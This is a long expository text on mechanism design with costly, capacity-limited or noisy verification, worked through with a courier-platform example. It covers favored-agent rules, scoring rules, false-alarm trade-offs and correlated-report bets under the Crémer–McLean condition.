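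Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the favored agent's suitability is below *t*, and let *k* be the cost of checking it. Ben-Porath and colleagues define *T* so that the area under *F* up to *T* equals *k*. The best threshold is *T* − *k*. If suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the area is *T*²/2, so *T* = √(2*k*). A cost of 0.08 then gives a *T* of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.32.

B's net report exceeds 0.32 when B claims more than 0.4, and the platform then checks whichever courier made the higher claim. If B claims less than 0.4, A gets the post unchecked. At exactly 0.4 the platform is indifferent, because appointing A unchecked is worth 0.5 on average, and appointing the better of the two couriers is worth 0.58, or 0.5 after paying for the check. Averaged over all the claims A and B might make, the platform is left with 0.608 after paying for checks.

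A's report matters only when B claims more than 0.4, and in that case A must pass a check to win. B must always pass a check to win. Neither can gain by lying, even if it knows the other's report, so the platform does not have to keep reports secret.

### Why one favorite is enough

The four steps do not rule out a more complicated rule that does better. To rule one out, Ben-Porath and colleagues use the fact that a lie is worth the same to every courier that tells it. This is because a liar gets the post only if the platform appoints it without a check, and the chance of this does not depend on the courier's true suitability.

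Let *φ* be an honest courier's lowest chance of winning across all the suitabilities it could have. No report may give the courier more than a *φ* chance of winning unchecked, or a courier whose honest report wins with probability *φ* would send that report instead. Because checks are expensive, the platform sets the chance of winning unchecked to *φ*. If an honest report wins with probability *p*, the platform then checks and appoints the courier with probability *p* − *φ*. Raising *φ* by 0.01 saves 0.01 of a check on average, but the platform must appoint an unsuitable courier more often.

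For any threshold, the platform's payoff is linear in these guaranteed chances, so the platform does at least as well by giving the largest possible guarantee to one courier and none to the others. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule amounts to a favored-agent mechanism or a random choice among several equally good ones.

### Whom to favor

The designer should favor the agent with the highest *T* − *k*. That agent tends to have a high expected value, a less uncertain value, or a high checking cost. If checking A costs 0.08 and checking B costs 0.02, *T* − *k* is 0.32 for A and 0.18 for B, so the platform favors A.

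This gives couriers a reason to make themselves hard to check. By refusing to share its location history, B could raise the cost of checking B above 0.08 and become the favorite. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that a designer may have to depart from their mechanism where agents can do this. The mechanism may also look biased to the agents it does not favor.

The favorite may rarely win. In one of their examples, the favored agent is worth 1 on average but costs too much to check. The other agent costs almost nothing to check, and its value is spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.99. The threshold is 1, so the favorite wins slightly more than 1% of the time.

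If the platform can leave the post empty, it can treat the empty post as another courier, with a known value and no checking cost. In the example with equal costs, an empty post worth more than 0.32 would become the favorite. The platform would then appoint a courier only if its claim, minus the cost of a check, exceeded the value of the empty post.

### What more competitors do in each model

The threshold for checks before the award depends only on the favored agent, so it does not change when more couriers apply. The figures below compare the two kinds of check when suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each figure is the winner's average suitability, minus any checking costs.

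| Couriers | Platform knows suitability | Free check after the award, liar loses 80% | Check before the award, costing 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.691 | 0.829 |

The free check is better with two or three couriers, but with four or more it is worth paying for a check that can leave a liar with nothing. Having rivals also gives a courier a reason to lie before the award, but the courier has nothing to gain by lying if the platform checks it before then.

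The timing of the check does not by itself explain the difference. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that their model would be equivalent to that of Ben-Porath and colleagues if checks cost money and the designer could always take back the whole prize afterwards. A platform that could withhold a liar's entire monthly wage would lose nothing by waiting until the end of the month to check.

### Costly checks with limited punishment

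Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, studies the case where each check costs the designer *k* and a liar loses only a fraction *c* of its gain. If the designer cannot tell the agents apart beforehand, the best rule has one of three forms, depending on the number of agents. For *k* = 0.08, *c* = 0.8 and suitability spread evenly between 0 and 1, Li's formulas give the following rules.

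| Couriers | Best rule | Average suitability minus checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One threshold at 0.45, and the highest report above it wins | 0.596 |
| 3 | Two thresholds, at 0.69 and 0.77 | 0.636 |
| 4 or more | A random shortlist with a bar at 0.74 | 0.638 |

When checks are free, the best rule always pools the top claims, even with two couriers. When the platform has to pay for checks, it chooses at random more often among the lowest claims, which also makes weak couriers more willing to admit that they are weak. With two couriers, this random choice gives weak couriers a good enough chance of winning that the platform can still let the best courier win among the top claims.

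The platform never checks a winner whose report is below the lower threshold and always checks one whose report is above the upper threshold. Between the thresholds, the probability of a check rises with the report. With two couriers, the platform checks about 69% of winners that reported 0.5 and about 97% of those that reported 1. If *k*/*c* reaches 0.5, checks are no longer worthwhile and the platform should choose the winner at random.

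A weaker punishment can increase or decrease pooling at the top. It makes lies harder to deter, so top claims have to become less valuable. But the platform also needs more checks to deter the same lie, which encourages it to choose at random more often at the bottom. In Li's example with eight agents and a *k* of 0.4, the pool at the top grows and then shrinks as *c* rises from 0.8 to 1.

The number of agents can change which ones the designer should favor. Suppose couriers come from two groups with the same average suitability, but one group varies more. Li finds that the platform should favor the more predictable group when there are few couriers, as in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues. When there are many, it should favor the more varied group, because that group produces more highly suitable couriers. If one group is simply better than the other and there are many couriers, the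 platform should ignore the weaker group.

These rules require the designer to know how suitability is distributed. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* considers a designer who makes repeated awards without this knowledge, with costly audits after each award and limited punishments.

### Fewer checks than tasks

Sometimes the number of checks is limited, for example because the platform has only one inspector. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a designer who has several identical tasks to assign and can check fewer agents than there are tasks. The checks are free and perfect, and take place before the tasks are assigned.

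In one example, three agents compete for two tasks, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer can check only one agent. Giving the tasks to the two best agents would yield 1.25 on average, compared with 1 for a random choice. But if the two highest reports always won, the designer could check only one of the winners, so the weakest agent, who would get nothing by being honest, might get away with a lie.

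A safe alternative is to check the highest report, give that agent one task, and hold a lottery between the other two agents for the second. This yields 1.125. It also deters lying by more than it needs to, since a liar is sure to be checked if its lie makes any difference. The best rule uses up this slack by sometimes awarding both tasks on merit:

- An agent that reports more than 0.45 gets a task if its report is one of the two highest.
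- An agent that reports between 0.35 and 0.45 gets a task on merit only if its report is the highest.
- The designer checks one of these winners at random and awards any remaining task by lottery.

This yields 1.223, so a single check recovers almost 90% of the difference between a random choice and full knowledge. The weakest agent gets a task 34.8% of the time if it is honest. If it claims 1, it is always among the winners, but the designer checks it 65.2% of the time, so it still gets a task 34.8% of the time.

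The calculation works only if agents do not know each other's reports. If a weak agent learned that both of its rivals were above 0.45, it would have no chance of winning honestly and would do better to lie. The favored-agent mechanism does not have this weakness.

Checks are worth less when agents arrive one at a time and the designer must decide on each immediately. For this case, Taori (2026) proves in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* that, as long as tasks outnumber the remaining checks, giving the next agent a task unchecked is as good as checking the agent if its claim exceeds a threshold and giving it a task only if it passes.

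With the same three agents, two tasks and one check, the designer can give the first agent a task unchecked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The designer can then check the second agent if it claims more than 0.5, and give the last task to the third agent if the second does not qualify. This adds 0.625 on average, for a total of 1.125. Alternatively, the designer can use the check on the first agent if it claims more than 0.5. This happens half the time, and the average total is then 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Otherwise both remaining agents get a task, and the average total is 1. The overall average is again 1.125.

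The equality no longer holds once there are as many checks as tasks. Taori finds that checking claims above the threshold is then strictly better, because giving out a task unchecked leaves the designer with a check it can never use.

### When payments are possible

If agents can pay for the task, the problem may disappear. Patel and Urgun (2024), in *Costly Verification and Money Burning*, consider agents that each keep a fixed share of the extra output they would produce with a scarce resource. The most productive agent then gains the most, so the designer can simply auction the resource.

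An auction would not help with the post at the station. The wage is fixed and every courier may want the post equally, so a high bid would not show where the courier is based. Ben-Porath and colleagues make the same point about any prize whose value to the recipient is unrelated to its value to the designer. If the platform tied the courier's pay to its observed performance, as in payment after execution, the more suitable couriers would have a reason to bid more.

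The platform could also pay weak couriers for their honesty instead of sometimes giving them the post. Suppose the post is worth 100 to each courier, the highest report wins, and *c* is 0.8. Claiming a suitability of 1 is then worth 20 to a liar. If there are two couriers, a courier with a suitability of 0.05 expects to gain 5 by reporting honestly, so the platform pays that courier 15 for applying. Raising every courier's expected gain to at least 20 costs the platform 4 on average, and the best courier always wins. But with ten couriers, most have almost no chance of winning, and the average cost rises to about 150, more than the post is worth to the winner.

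Fines reduce the platform's spending on checks before the award. If all couriers value the post equally and a liar also pays a fine equal to that value, the platform can check half as often under Ben-Porath and colleagues' formulas. This has the same effect as halving the cost of each check, so with a cost of 0.08, B needs to claim only 0.28 instead of 0.4 before the platform considers it.

A seller can do better with deposits and deferred inspection than by posting a price. But *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* notes that the best such scheme may be too complex to use in practice, because buyers would need calculus to confirm that honesty is in their interest.

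Where payments are impossible, organizations sometimes make applicants waste effort instead, for example on long forms. Patel and Urgun find that the best rule either relies on checks alone or combines them with wasted effort. In the combined rule, agents whose value is below the cost of a check face only paperwork, which increases with the value they claim. Agents with higher values all do the same amount of paperwork, and the designer checks higher claims more often. Paperwork separates agents in this model because the more productive ones gain more from the resource. Couriers who all want the post equally would be willing to fill in the same forms, so paperwork would not separate them.

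## Evidence that contains errors

In the last two sections, checks sometimes missed a lie but almost never flagged an honest courier. Real evidence can lead to both kinds of error. A false alarm is a check that marks an honest report as a lie, and large fines make false alarms costly.

### How honest couriers fail checks

The reachability check flags a courier whose reports imply a speed above 50 km/h. Suppose an honest courier drives 4.1 km in five minutes, which is about 49 km/h. If an error of 50 meters in each position reading puts the two reports 4.2 km apart, the implied speed is 50.4 km/h and the check flags the courier. The check also flags the courier if the positions are accurate but the phone sets a fast clock back by 15 seconds between the reports, because the implied speed is then nearly 52 km/h.

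Clock drift can also look like a profitable lie. A phone whose clock is two minutes slow records a 2:00 arrival as 1:58, which adds two minutes to the courier's idle time. Chance delays cause a similar problem, because a courier held up by traffic looks the same as one who started farther away and lied about it.

None of these couriers has lied, but the platform sees only that the report and the evidence disagree.

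### What false alarms cost

Suppose the platform checks the winner before the pickup. If the winner fails, it loses the job and pays a fine. A check that catches half of all lies needs a fine of 6 to deter courier A. Courier B gains 2 by being honest, but if the check wrongly flags it with probability *f*, its expected gain is

(1 − *f*) × 2 − *f* × 6 = 2 − 8*f*.

B will therefore take part only if its false-alarm rate is at most 25%. For an honest gain *h* and a fine *F*, the highest acceptable rate is *h*/(*h* + *F*).

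| Honest gain | Highest false-alarm rate, fine of 6 | Highest false-alarm rate, fine of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

B's gain is its lead over the best losing score, so it shrinks as that score gets closer to B's. If A were 7 minutes away instead of 8, B would gain only 1.

These figures assume that B's payment stays fixed. If all three couriers face the same risk, each will raise its ask to cover it, and the platform will pay for the errors in its own check. The higher asks also increase the payment a liar would receive. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, deterring A then requires a fine of 9, and the platform pays B 13 instead of 10.

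False alarms also weaken the case for rare checks and large fines, because raising the fine makes up for missed lies but makes each false alarm more expensive for an honest courier. Suppose the platform uses a check that catches 50% of lies and wrongly flags 25% of honest couriers, but applies it to only one winner in five. It then catches 10% of lies and flags 5% of honest couriers. The fine has to be 54, so at the original payment B expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 54 = −0.8 and stays away. Ferraioli and Ventre calculate how high fines must be when a checking device is faulty.

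Alternatively, a mechanism can avoid punishing a false report as such. In *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (2012), an agent can still be paid after a check shows that its report was false. The compensation-and-bonus mechanism also works this way because it pays agents for the time they actually took.

### Proper scoring rules

A platform can also use imperfect evidence without deciding who lied, by paying agents through a scoring rule, which sets a payment based on a report and an observed result. The rule is proper if an honest report gives the agent the highest expected payment, whatever the agent believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives less. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (Koumpis, Kar and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known rule to Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for assessing weather forecasts.

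Meir and colleagues use a version that pays

2*yr* − *r*²,

where *r* is the report and *y* is the result. Suppose a courier has a 60% chance of arriving on time and has to report that chance. The result is 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late.

| Reported chance | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
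| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A courier that exaggerates gets more when it is on time but loses more when it is late. On average, a false report reduces its payoff by the square of the difference between the report and the truth.

The rule rewards couriers for predicting what the evidence will show. If a faulty clock marks one in ten punctual arrivals as late, a courier with a 60% chance of arriving on time does best to report 54%. Random errors are harmless if they average out, but a consistent error distorts the report.

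### Paying by noisy checks

Under Meir and colleagues' cutoff mechanism for paying couriers on standby, an honest courier never receives less than its true value, a number between 0 and 1, as long as the checks are accurate. With noisy checks it can receive less, because a wrong reading would make it pay the full penalty.

Meir and colleagues therefore relax this requirement, so an honest courier only has to receive at least its true value on average. They assume the reading is right on average, but the designer does not need to know how the errors are distributed.

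The platform cannot simply apply the scoring rule to the couriers it checks and pay the others what they claim. A courier worth nothing could claim 0.01. It would gain 0.01 if unchecked and lose only 0.0001 on average if checked, so the platform would have to check 99% of such claims to deter them. Meir and colleagues prove that this approach works only if the platform checks everyone.

Their linear mechanism instead applies a scoring rule to each courier's average payment:

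- The platform checks a courier that claims *r* with probability *r*.
- A courier that it does not check receives *r* + 1/4.
- A courier that it checks receives 2*y* − 3/4, where *y* is the reading.

A courier with a true value of *t* that claims *r* receives an average payment of 1/4 + 2*tr* − *r*², which is highest when *r* = *t*. A courier with a true value of 0.6 that claims 0.6 receives 0.85 if unchecked and 0.45 on average if checked, which averages 0.61 overall. If it claims 1, the platform always checks it, and it receives 0.45 on average. A courier also cannot gain by deliberately producing a bad reading.

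An honest courier is overpaid by (*t* − 1/2)² on average, which is at most 1/4. The penalty cap must be at least 0.75, because a courier with a reading of 0 has to pay that much.

The polynomial mechanism generalizes this idea. Raising one setting brings the average payment closer to the true value but requires more checks. A second setting reduces checks by using larger penalties. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these results.

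| First setting | Average overpayment | Share checked, cap of 1 | Share checked, cap of 4 | Share checked by the cutoff mechanism with perfect checks, cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.048 | 51% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 63% | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 74% | 65% | 21% |

The last column shows how often the cutoff mechanism checks when the average overpayment is held the same. With noise, it needs several times as many checks for the same accuracy.

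Meir and colleagues' simulations with SAT scores show a similar gap. The cutoff mechanism with perfect checks and no fine still did better than the polynomial mechanism with noisy checks and a cap of 4. With noisy checks, the designer could greatly reduce the average overpayment (the bias) but had less control over the number of checks. Meir and colleagues offer no mechanism between the linear one and paying everyone the maximum without checks. The simulations calculated averages for honest students and did not test whether students would be honest.

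The polynomial mechanism keeps honesty a dominant strategy, but it needs penalties. Meir and colleagues conjecture that under limited liability, the designer can do no better than choose at random between checking everyone and paying everyone the maximum.

Their histogram mechanism avoids penalties by giving up dominant strategies. It requires the designer to know exactly how many agents have each value. Suppose the platform knows that two of its ten couriers are worth 0.9, but three claim to be. It checks all three and pays them by a scoring rule that gives honest couriers almost exactly their true value on average. If more than one value has too many claims, it checks only the couriers who claim the highest of those values. In the only equilibrium, everyone is honest and the platform checks nobody. Meir and colleagues call this a "toy mechanism" and think a designer is unlikely to have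 such exact information.

### Using past reports as evidence

Sometimes a designer sees only part of the truth. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2023) studies households with solar panels. The meter shows only net use, which is consumption minus what the panels produce. The electricity company wants to charge for total consumption, so it has to ask the household for that figure. A household cannot report less than the meter shows, but it can hide the consumption its panels cover.

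In each period, the household pays the amount it reports. From the second period on, it also pays a penalty equal to a fixed rate times the change since its last report. A household that under-reports therefore risks a penalty if a later meter reading forces it to report more.

Suppose a household always uses 10 units, and the meter shows either 10 or nothing with equal probability. There are two periods, and the meter shows nothing in the first. An honest household pays 10 in each period, for a total of 20. A household that reports zero pays nothing in the first period. In the second, the meter shows 10 half the time, and the household then pays 10 plus 10 times the penalty rate. Its average payment is 5 plus 5 times the rate, so lying saves no money on average if the rate is at least 3.

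If the meter reveals full use with probability *p* and there are *T* periods, the lowest rate that keeps the household honest throughout is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) / (*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)^(*T* − 1)).

In the example, the rate falls to about 2.07 with five periods and approaches 2 as the number of periods grows. At a rate of 1.5 with five periods, the household reports zero until the meter first reveals its use, then reports honestly, because reporting zero again would bring another penalty.

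The meter never shows more than the household uses, so it cannot wrongly expose an honest household. But the penalty works as intended only if true use stays the same. If an honest household's use rises from 10 to 15, it pays an extra 10 at a penalty rate of 2. Wu and colleagues argue that electricity use is fairly stable, especially at industrial sites. A platform might use the method for a courier's home base, but not for the courier's current position, because honest couriers would pay a penalty for moving.

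If the meter can show any amount up to full use, no finite rate makes households completely honest. If every amount is equally likely and there are ten periods, a rate of about 5.2 ensures that households report at least 80% of their use, and a rate of about 10.6 ensures at least 90%.

### Choosing a test to fit the report

A platform with several imperfect checks can choose one after hearing the courier's claim. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) study a designer that gives each agent one pass-fail test, chosen based on the agent's report. The agent's chance of passing depends on its type, but any agent can fail on purpose. If the platform gave jobs to couriers that failed to photograph the station, a courier standing outside the station could get one by not sending a photograph.

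Suppose a courier claims to be near the station, and the platform can ask for a photograph or ask a question about the street.

| | Near courier passes | Far courier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 90% | 45% |
| Question | 60% | 40% |
| Photograph, with one pass in three rejected at random | 60% | 30% |

The last row shows that the photograph can replace the question. Near couriers pass as often as before and far couriers pass less often, so the platform can get any result it could have got with the question. Ball and Kattwinkel call the photograph more discerning for near couriers. If each type has a test that is more discerning than all the others, the designer never needs any other test for agents who report that type.

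The designer's problem then depends only on each type's chance of passing as each other type. If honest agents always pass, the condition for this is that a direct lie passes at least as often as a chain of smaller lies. For example, if a far courier passes as middling half the time and a middling courier passes as near half the time, a far courier must pass as near at least a quarter of the time. When every chance is 0 or 1, this becomes the nested range condition.

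In Ball and Kattwinkel's main applications, similar types are harder to tell apart, and an agent that fails a test loses only the deal. They mainly discuss a seller, but note that the model also fits a buyer who can partly verify a supplier's costs. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to the platform, couriers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a courier that misstates its cost by *z* passes the test with probability *e*^(−*z*). A courier that lies by 0.1 then passes about 90% of the time.

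Without a test, the platform's best offer is a flat 0.5. With the test, Ball and Kattwinkel's formulas imply that it should hire couriers with costs up to 0.57, paying from 0.43 for the lowest cost to 0.57 for the highest. A courier with no costs could claim a cost of 0.57, but it would pass the test only 57% of the time and so earn 0.32 on average, instead of 0.43. The platform's average net benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.27.

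This test is useful because even a lie of 0.01 has about a 1% chance of failing it. A distance-based check with a fixed tolerance often adds nothing, because it lets every small lie through. But these applications assume that honest agents always pass, so they don't account for false alarms.

### Tolerance bands

The simplest way to allow for error is to ignore small discrepancies. Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 meters, and the platform flags couriers whose measured distance exceeds their claimed distance by more than some tolerance. Suppose also that a lie of 100 meters wins a job worth 6 to the courier. The figures are then as follows.

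| Tolerance | Honest couriers flagged | Lies of 100 m caught | Fine needed | Average fine per honest courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 16% | 84% | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 100 m | 2.3% | 50% | 6 | 0.14 |
| 150 m | 0.1% | 16% | 32 | 0.04 |

Here, a wide band with a large fine costs honest couriers the least, because widening the band reduces false alarms by a larger proportion than it reduces detections. Checking fewer couriers reduces both by the same proportion. Very large position errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts, for example between tall buildings, and more honest couriers would then be fined 32.

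The band still permits lies smaller than the one it was designed to deter. With a 150-meter tolerance, the platform catches a 50-meter lie only 2.3% of the time. If that lie is enough to win the same job, the courier gains about 5 on average despite the fine.

### Penalties that grow with the discrepancy

A penalty that grows with the size of the lie avoids a sharp limit. Suppose a courier earns 1 for each minute it takes off its reported delay, and the platform charges a multiple of the squared difference between the reported and actual delay. If the multiple is 0.1, the most profitable lie is 5 minutes and gains the courier 2.5; if it is 0.5, the most profitable lie shrinks to 1 minute and gains 0.5.

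Small lies are still profitable, as they were when the chance of detection grew with the square of the lie. A steeper penalty makes the most profitable lie smaller, but honest couriers then pay more for chance delays. If these delays have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, an honest courier pays an average of 0.4 with the lower multiple and 2 with the higher one, and 2 is all that B earns. A platform that knew the usual size of the delays could refund the average penalty, but individual couriers would still risk a penalty larger than the refund.

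Koumpis and colleagues find the same trade-off in electricity markets where buyers report their demand a day ahead. Some buyers also own generators that earn more when the market runs short, so they gain by under-reporting. Because the market operator can't see what each buyer uses, the proposed penalty, which is based on a scoring rule, depends on how much a buyer's report worsens the forecast of the total shortfall. Koumpis and colleagues prove that in a large market, doubling the steepness of the penalty halves the upper bound on what a buyer can still gain by lying. But a steeper penalty also costs honest buyers more if their demand differs from the average.

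### Judging a courier over many tasks

Averaging over many tasks makes it easier to tell habitual lying from bad luck. Suppose chance delays have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and a courier always claims to be 2 minutes closer than it is. A single late arrival is weak evidence of lying. Over 64 tasks, the standard deviation of the average delay falls to half a minute. If the platform flags couriers that average more than 1 minute late, it catches about 98% of those that always lie by 2 minutes and wrongly flags about 2% of honest ones.

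This method permits occasional lies. A courier that lies by 2 minutes on one task in ten adds only 0.2 minutes to its average, and the platform flags that courier about 5% of the time. The courier can save its lies for the most valuable jobs. A review of past reports also does little to deter a courier that plans to leave soon.

The platform can respond to a poor record by offering less work instead of charging a fine. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) studies a designer that receives an imperfect signal about a project's quality halfway through. In its main example, the best mechanism increases the project's later funding after a good signal and cuts it after a bad one. An unlucky honest courier would then lose some future jobs but owe no money.

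More data does not correct an error that is the same every time. If a faulty clock always makes an honest courier seem 2 minutes late, the courier's record looks like that of one that lies by 2 minutes on every task, and the platform will almost certainly flag the courier after 64 tasks.

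## Comparing one agent's report with another's

The platform can sometimes test a report without an inspection by asking a second agent about the same fact. Suppose two couriers ride down the same street a few minutes apart, and each reports whether it was blocked. The platform pays extra for a detour, so a courier that found the street clear may gain by saying it was blocked. A van can park or drive off between the two visits, so honest reports agree only 80% of the time, whether a courier found the street blocked or clear.

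The platform adds a side bet to each courier's pay. The courier receives 1 if the two reports agree and pays 4 if they disagree.

| Courier's report | Chance of agreement | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 |
| False | 20% | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 |

An honest courier breaks even, and a courier gains from lying only if the lie is worth more than 3. Doubling the stakes deters lies worth up to 6, but a courier must then be able to lose 8, and an honest courier loses that much on one trip in five. The platform never finds out whether the street was blocked. Honesty is a courier's best choice only if the other courier is honest too, so truthful reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

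### The Crémer–McLean condition

A bet on simple agreement can fail when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose streets are rarely blocked and couriers have these expectations about each other's reports.

| What the courier saw | Other reports "blocked" | Other reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A courier that found the street blocked would match the other courier's report more often by reporting "clear". The platform can remove this incentive to lie by offering a different bet for each report. A courier that reports "blocked" wins 6 if the other does too, and otherwise pays 4. A courier that reports "clear" wins 1 if the other does too, and otherwise pays 9. On average, honest couriers break even on either bet and liars lose 3.

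Bets like these exist whenever the table, read as a matrix, meets a condition named after two economists. The matrix has a row for each of the agent's types and a column for each combination of reports the others might make. The condition is that no type's row is a weighted average of the other types' rows. If *p*(· | *t*) is the row for type *t*, there must be no weights *c*_*u* ≥ 0 for which

*p*(· | *t*) = Σ *c*_*u* *p*(· | *u*),

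where the sum runs over all types *u* other than *t*. A stricter version requires the rows to be linearly independent, so that the rank of the matrix equals the number of types.

The condition fails if all the rows are the same, because an agent's type then doesn't help predict what others will report. It also fails if a courier can find the street blocked, partly blocked or clear, but the other courier can report only "blocked" or "clear". With three rows and two columns, one row always lies between the others or matches one of them. Suppose the row for "partly blocked" is 0.25 and 0.75, the average of the other two. If the bet attached to a "partly blocked" report breaks even on average for honest couriers, the average results for couriers who falsely report it after finding the street blocked and those who do so after finding it clear must add up to zero, so at least one of these groups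 loses nothing. Letting the other courier report "partly blocked" too would add a third column, and the condition could then hold.

### What the designer gains

The condition comes from work on selling. In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, Crémer and McLean (1985) gave sufficient conditions for a seller to capture all the gains from trade, even when only the buyers know what the item is worth to them. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they described exactly when this is possible, both when honesty must be a dominant strategy and under the weaker Bayes-Nash standard.

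In a task auction, the platform would pay only what the work costs the agent who does it. Suppose two couriers bid in a second-price auction. Each has a cost of 5 or 20, and 80% of the time their costs are the same, perhaps because roadworks affect both. A low-cost courier makes a profit only when its rival's cost is 20, which happens 20% of the time. It then earns 15, so its average profit is 3. A high-cost courier never makes a profit.

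The platform now charges each courier an entry fee of 4 if the *other* courier asks for 5, and pays that courier 1 if the other asks for 20. A low-cost courier expects to pay 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, its whole profit, while a high-cost courier expects to break even. Neither can change its fee by changing its own ask, so honest asks remain a dominant strategy. An ordinary scoring rule would also reward honesty, but it gives the designer little control over what each type of courier expects to receive. According to *Elicitability* (2025), this is why Crémer and McLean did not use one.

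The participation constraint holds only on average. A low-cost courier that meets a low-cost rival earns nothing from the job and still owes 4. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that a seller cannot in general capture the whole gain if no buyer is allowed to end up worse off.

### When couriers pay each other

In these examples the platform collects the losses and pays the winnings. If the couriers settled their bets among themselves, B would have a reason to contradict A's honest report, because B would collect A's loss. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, call this "rigging the lottery" and show when a designer can prevent it.

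Letting a third courier hold the stakes and ignoring that courier's report is not always enough. The third courier also knows something about the street, so it can sometimes predict that it will lose money. It might then refuse to take part, according to a 2004 draft of the paper.

Kosenok and Severinov solve this by finding an agent who cannot be the liar. For example, suppose A and B each report whether their own road is clear, and C reports whether its road is busy. If A's and B's roads are both clear, C's road is busy half the time. If only A's road is blocked, drivers divert to C's road, which is busy 80% of the time. If only B's road is blocked, fewer drivers reach C's road, and it is busy 20% of the time.

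When A and B both report clear roads, A pays B 1 if C reports a busy road, and B pays A 1 if C does not. Honest couriers break even on average. If A is lying, it loses 0.6 on average and B gains 0.6. If B is lying, the reverse happens. More busy reports from C than expected are evidence that A is lying and B is not, so B can safely receive A's money. Kosenok and Severinov use transfers like these in a three-agent example and add others to deter the remaining lies, including C's.

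Their identifiability condition requires that, for every pattern of reports that differs from the honest one, some agent makes a report that its own lying could not explain if everyone else were honest. Together with the Crémer–McLean condition, this allows the designer to carry out any rule with a nonnegative expected total benefit, while the agents' payments always add up to zero and no honest agent expects to lose. The designer can also divide the benefit among the agents in any way. If either condition fails, then for some preferences no such mechanism can be efficient.

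With only two agents, identifiability and the Crémer–McLean condition cannot both hold, because identifiability requires the agents' types to be independent, and the Crémer–McLean condition fails when they are. With three agents who have two types each, 87.5% of possible distributions are identifiable. With more agents, or if one of the three has more types, almost all are.

### Losses that agents cannot bear

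The main practical objection is that the bets may require large losses. Let *a* be an honest courier's chance of winning the bet, *b* a liar's chance, and *g* the gain from the lie. If an honest courier breaks even, it must be able to lose

*g* × *a*/(*a* − *b*).

Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability*, report a formula of this form from earlier work on a single agent whose costs are related to something that becomes public later, such as another firm's results. For a lie worth 6, the formula gives the following losses when the chances of agreement are *a* and 1 − *a*.

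| Honest reports agree | Loss a courier must be able to bear |
|---|---|
| 95% | 6.3 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 60% | 18 |
| 51% | 153 |

A weak correlation is therefore enough in theory but may be useless in practice. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if agents have limited liability or dislike risk.

The platform can still use the correlation if it leaves couriers a profit. Under limited liability, it could pay 10 for agreement and nothing for disagreement. An honest courier then earns 8 on average from the bet and a lying one earns 2, so the bet still deters a lie worth 6, but it costs the platform 8 per honest courier. For groups that must balance their own payments, *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) gives an algorithm that calculates how much profit agents must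 keep if none of them may end up with a loss.

When a signal has several possible values, the usual bet keeps losses small by rewarding one value and charging the same amount for all the others. Danau and Vinella find that this can fail for agents with middling costs, because both lower-cost and higher-cost agents may want to imitate them. A bet with a reward, a large loss and an intermediate result is then more likely to get every agent to report truthfully.

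Large groups may need only small bets. Kosenok and Severinov cite work by McLean and Postlewaite on agents who are "informationally small", meaning that the designer can infer the facts accurately even if one agent lies. If twenty couriers have used the street, one false report hardly changes the platform's estimate, so the liar gains little.

### Not knowing the correlations

The platform has to know how often honest reports agree before it can set the stakes. Suppose it uses the doubled bet because it believes the figure is 80%, but the true figure is 70%. An honest courier then loses 1 on average. A liar loses 5 on the bet but gains 6 from the lie, for a net gain of 1. An error of ten percentage points is therefore enough to drive honest couriers away and reward dishonest ones.

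*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) calls Crémer and McLean's mechanisms "primarily theoretical" for this reason, and lists studies of how much data a designer would need to approximate them. A designer may not have to estimate the distribution first. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* describes Fu and colleagues' work on a seller with several candidate distributions and some public samples from the true one. The seller makes payments depend on the samples to try to capture the full gain whichever candidate is right.

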